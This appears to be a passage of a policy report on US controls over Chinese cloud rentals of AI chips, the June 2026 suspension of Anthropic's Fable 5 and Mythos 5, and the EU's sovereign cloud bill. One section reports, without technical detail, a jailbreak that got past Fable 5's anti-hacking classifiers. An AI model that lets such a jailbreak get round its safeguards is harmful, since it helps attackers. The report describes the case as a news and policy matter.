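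Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Some rentals that both sides thought were lawful may therefore end in dispute.

The Act would still add to BIS's powers. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and BIS says it is aimed at data centres in third countries. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent chips inside the United States, and the Act would let BIS control those rentals. The Act would also let BIS require a licence for the rental itself, whereas under the rule BIS's main threat against a Malaysian data centre that keeps its Chinese customers is to withhold the next shipment of chips.

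### The case for stopping the rentals

Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the supporters' view for the House: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A chip trains a model equally well whoever owns it. If renting adds 60% to China's compute, it undoes much of what the chip controls achieve. FDD Action (2026) argues that current law lets hostile users train models on controlled chips and gives BIS no authority to require a license. Baumgartner's examples of dangerous uses included tracking people with spyware, training AI for weapons of mass destruction and running automated cyberattacks.

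A developer that trains a model on rented chips for three months can also copy the weights to China and run the model there. If the United States then closes the account, the developer can't train its next model on those chips, but it keeps the one it has. This matters more because Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them, so a developer could train on rented Nvidia chips and serve its users from Huawei's.

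### The case for renting as leverage

A ban would give up oversight of Chinese developers and the power to cut them off, the two advantages Egan and Heim saw in keeping them on American machines. It would also send the developers' money to Huawei, along with bug reports that help Huawei improve its chips and software.

Suppose a Chinese developer earns 100 a year with rented Nvidia chips and would earn 70 with whatever Huawei could supply. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the United States can demand concessions worth up to 30, such as reporting the largest training runs and keeping military users off the developer's account. If the United States bans the rental, the developer loses 30 but no longer has any reason to make concessions.

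The choice depends on what the United States wants from the developer. A ban suits the aim of leaving the developer with less compute, but it wastes leverage that the United States could use to get the developer to behave better.

The argument holds only if somebody is watching the customer and can cut it off. American identity checks never took effect, and until November 2026 BIS did not think its powers covered cloud services. Many of the data centres also belong to companies in Southeast Asia, which the United States cannot give orders to as it can to Amazon. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. If American officials have to investigate such a company to learn who its customers are, its rentals have given them little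 oversight.

The Act could supply some of what is missing, since it lets BIS license rentals without requiring it to refuse them. BIS could allow a Chinese company to rent a limited number of chips on condition that the cloud company reports large training runs. People who want to preserve American leverage could therefore support the Act and still oppose a ban.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raises a different objection, that laws of this kind would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

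### Whether China would rely on rented chips

The main reply to the leverage argument is that, for its most important work, China will not rely on access that the United States can revoke. A military laboratory has little reason to train a missile-design model on machines that a foreign company operates. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies even from buying some Nvidia chips, which they would have owned rather than rented. The United States would then have more leverage over chatbots and shopping apps than over the uses that most worry its officials.

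A ban has a similar weakness, because it would affect a laboratory that never rented chips only indirectly, by leaving it with weaker commercial models to build on. That effect could still be important. Moonshot and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a military laboratory can download a model that somebody else trained on rented chips.

The leverage may also shrink whatever the United States does. China was funding its own chips long before anyone proposed a ban on rentals, and as those chips improve, the developer in the example might earn 80 or 90 without Nvidia. If the United States saves its leverage for a crisis in 2030, it may have little left by then. A ban would probably make Chinese chips improve faster, but Huawei could not replace the lost compute soon. The 670,000 rented H100-equivalents equal about three-quarters of what Huawei will make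 in 2026, and Huawei already has more demand than it can meet.

Over the next few years, a well-enforced ban would probably take far more compute from Chinese developers than Huawei could replace. The case for continuing to rent them chips is stronger if enforcement is poor, or if the United States cares more about its influence in the 2030s than about China's next few models.

### Renting, selling and refusing

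The United States can let Chinese companies rent chips, let them buy chips, or refuse both. Renting has two rows in this comparison because its results depend largely on who owns the data centre.

| | What the United States can see | What it can take back | Demand left for Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from an American cloud | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses, if the law requires records | Access, within hours, but not models already trained | Lowest, unless Beijing restricts renting |
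| Renting from a foreign data centre | What the operator chooses or has to report | The operator's future chip supply | Also low |
| Selling chips to China | What the exporter and buyer declare | Future sales and support | Lower than under refusal, unless Beijing blocks purchases |
| Refusing both | Little, apart from what intelligence agencies find | Nothing further | Highest |

Conditions on sales can make selling chips more like renting them. Chinese buyers of H200 chips, for example, must screen remote users. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for American government audits. Such software could show where a chip is, but that is different from being able to close its user's account.

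BIS says the November rule brings protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments. The leverage argument would instead justify easier terms for a chip in an American company's data centre than for one that a Chinese company owns in Beijing. Refusing access gives the United States the least information, and some of the resulting demand goes to smugglers rather than Huawei. At a Senate hearing in December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

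### Signs of Chinese companies preparing

Fear of losing access does not appear to have been enough to drive Chinese companies away from rented chips. They had plenty of warning, since the House had voted twice to control remote access and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the November rule as imminent a few days before it appeared. Yet estimates of their rentals in 2026 remained very large, and no major Chinese developer appears to have said publicly that it gave up rented chips because of the bill.

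Chinese companies may still have been preparing for a ban. They cannot stockpile rented computing as they did foreign memory chips, but they can bring training runs forward, so expecting a ban could make them rent more at first. They can also keep renting while they adapt their software to Chinese chips. Within weeks of the November rule, DeepSeek published code for running a model on Huawei's chips. But such work takes months, and Beijing had been urging companies to use Chinese chips since 2025, so the rule is unlikely to have been the main cause.

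In July Freshfields advised data centre operators to review their contracts and customer checks in case the Act passed. After the November rule, Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might then rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough to answer many users' questions but not to support a large training run.

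An operator in Malaysia or Indonesia that cannot get a license has to choose between its Chinese customers and its future supply of Nvidia chips. If operators choose the chips, as Turkish banks dropped Russia's Mir card to protect their dollar business, Chinese customers will lose access to the rented chips whether or not those customers have found a substitute.

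## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, while Congress was still considering whether to let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips, the department used its existing powers to order Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order went to a model company, not a cloud provider, and nobody lost access to rented chips. But users in allied countries suddenly lost two of the most capable AI models because of an American decision, and critics of cloud controls expect that kind of shock to drive users away.

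### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence.

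American officials already had doubts about who was in that group. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic over the military's use of its models and told federal agencies to stop using them.

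### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the US treasury secretary on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic did not withdraw them, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

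Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models running.

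### How dangerous the jailbreak was

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's (2026) *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

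Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But *The Anthropic episode*, by Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, for much the same reason. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something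 they could already do with a Chinese model.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required a license for foreigners from every country.

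BIS was not enforcing 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, and the letter did not rely on it. Kessler told Congress that BIS could issue such letters without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which it normally seeks for licenses.

The order raises a legal difficulty because someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases either one, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The order also departed from BIS's earlier position on remote access, which prompted the Remote Access Security Act.

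The department could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model from its answers. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the rules still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what his evidence was and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later.

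Foreign customers gained little from the order's weak legal basis, because they lost access within hours and a lawsuit takes much longer. To work like the binding promise in Clayton and colleagues' model, a law would have to stop the government before customers lost service, or at least let a court restore it within days.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order let American citizens and permanent residents keep using both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

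Suppose a software company in Ohio builds Fable 5 into a tool for its staff and customers. Anthropic knows the company's name and how it pays, but not that one of the company's engineers is a Varnian on a temporary visa or that a Varnian hospital uses the tool. Under the order, Anthropic would need a license to serve either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies in this position to find every tool that called the two models and work out which foreign employees could reach them.

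To apply Lutnick's order only to foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request. The 2024 know-your-customer (KYC) proposal would not have provided that information. It covered account holders and their owners, not everyone who submitted a request, and it would have exempted the Ohio company as an American customer.

The government could restrict access to Mythos 5 more precisely, because Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the license requirement in a second letter for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, remained unavailable to everyone.

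Better identity checks would therefore have allowed a narrower order, which could have spared Americans and trusted organisations abroad. They would also have made such an order easier for the government to issue and keep in force. The House members were worried partly about American businesses and researchers who relied on these models, and fewer Americans would have had reason to complain if Anthropic had been able to shut out only foreigners.

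In this case, though, the checks might have made little difference at first. Christakis points out that officials initially asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone and seem to have been content when it did.

### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models, pass on reports of serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing.

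In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

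As in Clayton and colleagues' model, the government withheld access until it got concessions. But the concessions came from an American company that wanted to serve its customers, and the foreign customers had nothing to offer that would end the suspension. Good behavior by a European bank could not have prevented this suspension or protected the bank from another.

Switching to another American developer might not have helped such a bank much. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer announced it would release its newest models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before releasing a model.

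### Alarm in Europe and Britain

European politicians responded within hours. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, called for more support for Mistral, the French AI company. Christakis lists similar reactions from the centrist Gabriel Attal and the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon. The presidential election due in 2027 gave all of them reason to speak strongly, but such broad agreement would also make it easier for a French government to spend money on the problem.

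In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called access to capable models a question of national defence (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted Fable 5 back and wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

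The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. It had published a package of laws on technological sovereignty nine days before the order. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cut-offs were becoming normal, and asked for more European computing power and research on frontier models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

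Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the idea of an American cut-off seriously before that weekend (Birchall, 2026, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*). This supports the suggestion that a first cut-off alarms people who had never thought about their dependence. But Warner also said that most executives he spoke to still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% of respondents said cost and performance mattered more.

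### The argument that this was not a "kill switch"

Christakis disagrees with the many Europeans who described the order as a "kill switch", a way for the United States to turn off Europe's technology. Americans lost the models too, and the government had first asked for a withdrawal that would affect everyone. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because export control, which applies to foreigners, was the only legal tool officials could use immediately.

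He finds no alternative that would have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw a product. No American agency can recall an AI model the way it might recall a drug.

Christakis still criticises the order because it did not apply to an American criminal but barred a French engineer who protected a hospital's network. He also says Europeans are wrong to claim they are better off without such models, because their banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do.

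His account of the government's motives is persuasive, but motives matter less to the objection to cloud controls than to diplomacy. A customer cut off by accident needs a backup as much as one cut off deliberately. An accident may even be more worrying, because good relations with Washington offer no protection against it. The motives matter more for how often this might happen again, because a government that wanted to punish Europe could do so in any trade dispute, whereas a safety order requires at least a plausible danger.

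### Contracts or European models

Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that Europe had a problem but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe would need several developers, because companies may stop publishing their models' weights.

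Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not think Europe can match models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, also gave reasons to doubt that Europe can match such models. He said Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years, and Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

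A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, since the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Compensation might have covered some of their losses. The more important part of Röttger's proposal is therefore the threat of retaliation, because a cut-off would then harm the American government too. The Emirates' agreement shows that a country can trade investment for access to chips, but also that the United States could easily withdraw that access.

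Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost of a race. That approach would work better for a company that summarises documents than for one that defends a power grid against attackers who have the best models.

### What changed after June

Mistral's financing offers the best comparison of decisions before and after the order.

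| Date in 2026 | Time from 12 June | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| 3 June | 9 days before | The European Commission publishes its sovereignty package |
| 16 June | 4 days after | The press reports that Mistral is in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion |
| July | 19 to 49 days after | Microsoft and Mistral announce a deal on computing infrastructure in Europe |
| 8 September | 88 days after | Mistral announces that it has raised €3 billion, about $3.5 billion, at a valuation of just over €21 billion, about $24 billion |

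The round was the largest ever for a European technology company, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral. A year earlier investors had valued the company at €11.7 billion (Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI*). Four days after the order, the press reported almost exactly the amount Mistral went on to raise, and the final valuation was only about 5% higher than reported. Investors rarely agree on a deal of that size in four days, so the talks had probably begun before the suspension, and the round may not reflect a rush to a European alternative. Alarm over the suspension may have helped to close the deal, but it does not seem to have changed the terms much.

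Mistral's €3 billion funding round also drew investors who weren't trying to escape American technology. Samsung led the round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of two co-leaders. The American companies Nvidia and Salesforce took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026). In the July deal, Microsoft, an American hyperscaler, agreed to spend billions of dollars on the European infrastructure of Mistral, Europe's best-known alternative to American AI.

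Mistral's sales are growing too. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that the company had more than 125 customers and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year (Howcroft and Landauro, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation*). He said that politics affected access to AI, without mentioning Anthropic. But growth was strongest in Asia and North America, not in Europe, where politicians had been most alarmed. A year-end target also cannot show whether sales sped up after 12 June.

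Anthropic's revenue is an equally poor measure of whether foreign customers lost confidence. Before the suspension, the company said its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. At that pace, revenue would rise by about 58% in two and a half months. If a tenth of the region's business then left, revenue would still be up by about 42%. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, similarly argues that two readings of the company's total revenue, taken about two and a half months apart, cannot isolate the effect of the suspension.

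The hyperscalers' share of the cloud market barely changed in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the suspension, but this is also weak evidence. Customers lost a model in June but kept their cloud service, and a large customer can take more than one quarter to move.

### What 18 days can show

The suspension caused much public alarm, but its effect on investment is much less certain. The Commission's package came before the suspension, and Mistral's funding talks probably did too. The order may have increased support for both, and any such effect would appear later in budgets and in how quickly governments pass laws. Christakis and the French politicians he criticises agree that Europe's dependence is real, so the case for spending to reduce it did not rest on this one event.

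Most customers had a good enough substitute on the first evening, since Anthropic's older models and those of other American developers still worked. For them, the easiest response to an American cut-off was to switch to another American model. Companies could also prepare for a cut-off by combining models from several countries. European models were further behind, however, and a defender who needed the full abilities of Mythos 5 had no equal replacement in Europe.

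The control achieved at least part of its purpose. The government got the jailbreak blocked and gained earlier access to Anthropic's future models, before foreign users had time to build anything that could weaken the government's position. It is more doubtful that the control kept a dangerous ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence, because Anthropic could reproduce the reported results with other models.

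Eighteen days is too short to test whether cut-offs drive users away for good. Governments usually set budgets once a year, and a large data centre takes years to plan and build. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do more damage and give them a stronger reason to leave.

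Customers did not know that the suspension would be short. While it was in force, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave 22 July as its median date for Fable 5's return, with a range extending to the end of January 2027. A company that took this forecast seriously had good reason to start testing alternatives in June. When Fable 5 returned three weeks before the median date, that company could stop paying for the tests, or keep a second supplier ready in case Lutnick used the right he had reserved.

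## Europe's sovereign cloud programme

The suspension of Anthropic's models ended before most European governments could have changed a budget. But the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had been working on Europe's dependence on American clouds since October 2024, and it published its bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act, nine days before the suspension. The bill would change what public bodies across the EU may buy, so if fear of American control drives customers away, Europe is one of the most likely places to see it happen.

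### A shrinking share of a growing market

EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the market, while the two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European companies still increased their sales because the whole market was growing fast. The market was worth about €70 billion in 2022 and may pass €200 billion by 2028.

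The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) attributes the American lead partly to American public spending. The CIA awarded Amazon a $600 million cloud contract in 2013, and larger government contracts followed. These contracts gave the American companies steady income and experience with strict security requirements just as European demand was emerging.

The size of the big American cloud providers now makes them hard for European rivals to catch. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud, a leading French provider, invested €361 million in its whole financial year. Amazon offers about 200 cloud services and OVHcloud about 80. More than a million people hold Amazon's cloud certificates, so a company that leaves Amazon may have to retrain its staff.

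The EU has 20% of the world's data centre capacity, compared with 42% for the United States. The EU's share includes data centres that American companies own or rent. Europe's share of AI compute is probably smaller, since only about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China.

### From surveillance to cut-offs

Europe's older worry was that the American government could read its data. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data wherever they store it. Investigators still need valid legal process, such as a warrant for the content of messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets intelligence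 agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad.

Storing data in Frankfurt does not protect it from American authorities if the provider is American. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities. Using a European provider does not fully protect the data either, because the CLOUD Act also covers foreign companies with enough business in the United States.

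These laws alarmed European governments and courts but did not drive customers away in large numbers. European providers lost almost half their market share between 2017 and 2022, a period that includes the passage of the CLOUD Act. The European Commission concedes that enforcing privacy law led to stronger contracts and tighter rules on data transfers but did little to reduce dependence. This suggests that customers who object to monitoring can often be satisfied without changing provider.

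Since 2025 European officials have worried more about losing service. The Commission's impact assessment cites the disconnection of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. It also discusses the American company Kyndryl's planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company. Solvinity helps run the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other departments. After a takeover, an American order to Kyndryl could interrupt that system.

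### What became of Gaia-X

Germany and France had already tried to reduce Europe's dependence with Gaia-X, a project they announced in 2019 and 2020. Its founders wanted to set common standards rather than run a cloud of their own, so that a customer could combine services from many smaller European providers and move data between them.

Gaia-X allowed American and Chinese cloud companies to join as members. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and one of the founders, left in 2021 in protest at their influence. Gaia-X later produced specifications, labels and projects for sharing data within industries, but no service that a ministry could buy in place of Microsoft's.

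Common standards also could not give European companies the money or customers they lacked. According to the European Commission, these companies mostly specialised, served one region or became partners of the hyperscalers rather than pooling their resources. The new bill instead uses public purchasing to create demand for European companies.

### Four levels of sovereignty

The bill would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and each level adds to those of the level below.

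| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | Yes |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and safeguards prevent a foreign state from reading data, disrupting the service or imposing its sanctions | Yes, if an auditor accepts the safeguards |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider, and staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved its home country |
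| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of the software it uses | No |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1, the lowest level. For the other levels, they would pay an independent auditor, who would recheck them every year. Level 1 would also exclude foreign-owned companies whose home country makes them report software flaws to the government before anyone has exploited them. China has such a rule, so even level 1 could exclude Alibaba while admitting Amazon.

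Every public body would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1. Within a year of the law taking effect, national governments would decide which public activities help to preserve "public order" and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. They would look at defence, policing, justice and border control, and at sectors such as energy, health and transport. The Commission could overrule a level it thought inappropriate. A body that had to change provider would get up to 12 months to do so.

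If the law takes effect at the end of 2027, the Portuguese government would have until the end of 2028 to decide whether hospital records need level 3. If it decides they do, a hospital that uses Microsoft might not move its records until the end of 2029. The hospital could also stay with Microsoft if no approved service met its needs, if it had recently sought bids and received no suitable ones, or if switching would cost disproportionately more.

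Private companies would have no such duty at first, though the Commission could later require those in critical sectors to assess their risks and act on them. Public bodies buying innovative cloud or AI services would also have to give some credit for European technology. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) puts the suggested maximum at 15 points out of 120, enough to decide only a close contest.

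### An offer to the United States

Level 3 has an exception that resembles the binding promise in Clayton and colleagues' model. The Commission could admit companies from a foreign country that meets six conditions. Among other things, the country must protect personal data adequately and keep its own cloud market open to European companies. It must also have no power to make a provider disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise, and it must have no measures that impede the supply of the most advanced technology.

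The United States does not meet these conditions today. American companies have to obey American sanctions, and the order to Anthropic showed that the government can also stop them from supplying their best models. Congress could allow American companies to compete for level 3 contracts by giving up those powers over services in Europe, but it is unlikely to give up so much for one part of the European public sector. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which may find the conditions easier to meet.

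### How much of the public sector would have to leave

A government that judged few activities important to public order could leave most of its offices at level 1, for which an American company's European subsidiary can qualify. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso, who works at the think tank Open Future, criticise this threshold and conclude that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives.

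Nobody can know how many contracts the stricter levels would cover until governments have made their assessments. If they covered a tenth, American companies could keep competing for the rest much as they do now. Governments have an incentive to set levels low, because they would pay for any move to another provider.

The bill was still a proposal in December 2026. Parliament and the national governments can amend it, and both must approve it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) shows that members of Parliament were pressing the issue in November. Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, welcomes a parliamentary report on the bill for resisting the Commission's enthusiasm for AI and data centres. Most of the opposition comes from outside the EU. According to European Parliament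 Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), these critics fear losing access to the EU market and consider the bill discriminatory.

### Tripling data centre capacity

The bill also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU had about 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, so it would need roughly 25 more. Each country adding data centres would designate at least one zone where developers could get permits within 12 months.

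The Commission estimates that demand for data centres in Europe exceeded capacity by almost 3 gigawatts in 2025. Only 7.4% of the space in Europe's main data centre markets was vacant, and asking prices for smaller leases had risen by 51% since 2022. Faster permits would help only where there is enough spare electricity. Data centres use 22% of Ireland's electricity, and fear of overloading the grid has in effect stopped new applications in Dublin.

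Unless European providers get a larger share of Europe's new data centre capacity, most of it could go to the American companies that Europe is trying to depend on less. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028, and they can often reserve space before a building opens. A French developer would have more chips nearby, but the United States could still order the chips' owner not to serve that developer.

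The bill itself provides little money. The Commission budgets about €9 million for its operations and €25 million for staff between 2028 and 2034, and expects other EU programmes to provide most of the funding. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says that the benefits would outweigh the costs and that most costs would be one-off, but gives no figure for either. Moving a ministry's software is a one-off cost, but keeping a cloud competitive is a recurring one because it needs new chips every few years.

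### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

Companies already sell several kinds of "sovereign" cloud in Europe. They differ in how much an American order could affect them.

| | Hyperscaler's European service | Joint venture | European provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own and which uses Microsoft's technology | OVHcloud |
| Owner | An American company | European companies, sometimes with an American minority partner | A European company |
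| Operator | A European subsidiary with staff in the EU | European staff running American software | Its own staff |
| What the United States could do | Order the parent company to cut off a customer | Stop software updates and support | Stop sales of chips and some software |
| Highest level it could probably reach | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A joint venture could keep running after an American order, but its software would gradually become outdated and insecure. It might also have trouble reaching level 3, because auditors would look for foreign influence through commercial ties as well as share ownership. A venture that could not operate without a Microsoft licence would have to explain why that did not give Microsoft control.

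France has allowed such ventures to handle some sensitive public data if they hold its SecNumCloud security label. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the bill as an attempt to extend ideas that countries have already tested, particularly SecNumCloud.

All three kinds of cloud mostly use American chips for AI. The bill's criteria cover software but not hardware, and at level 4 no foreign company may control how that software develops. Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's own software, so the bill, read literally, could allow a level 4 cloud to run entirely on Nvidia chips but reject the software those chips need. If auditors apply the rule strictly, Europe's most sensitive public bodies may have very little AI computing to choose from. Otherwise, they will still depend on an American company.

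### "Sovereignty washing"

Companies can currently call a service "sovereign" without meeting any common definition. European providers accuse their American rivals of "sovereignty washing", or selling a service as sovereign when a foreign government can still reach it. According to the Commission's summary of its consultations, the bill's audits appeal to many providers for this reason.

The American companies reply that they have reduced the danger through company structure, technology and contracts. Amazon has set up separate European companies to run its sovereign service. Customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that a provider under a CLOUD Act order can hand over only unreadable files. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if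 it lost.

Encryption protects stored files well against surveillance. It works less well for AI because a machine normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, though some newer chips can keep the data hidden from the cloud company during computation. Encryption also can't stop a provider from cutting off access. A promise to go to court would help if a judge acted quickly, but Anthropic's customers lost access within hours of the American order. A copy of the code could keep a service running only if European staff had the machines and the practice to run it.

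These safeguards may be enough for a school or a town council. Level 2 would be harder for an auditor to judge, because an American-owned provider has to show that it has prevented foreign disruption. Its European subsidiary can promise to ignore an American order, but its parent company would face penalties in the United States if it allowed this.

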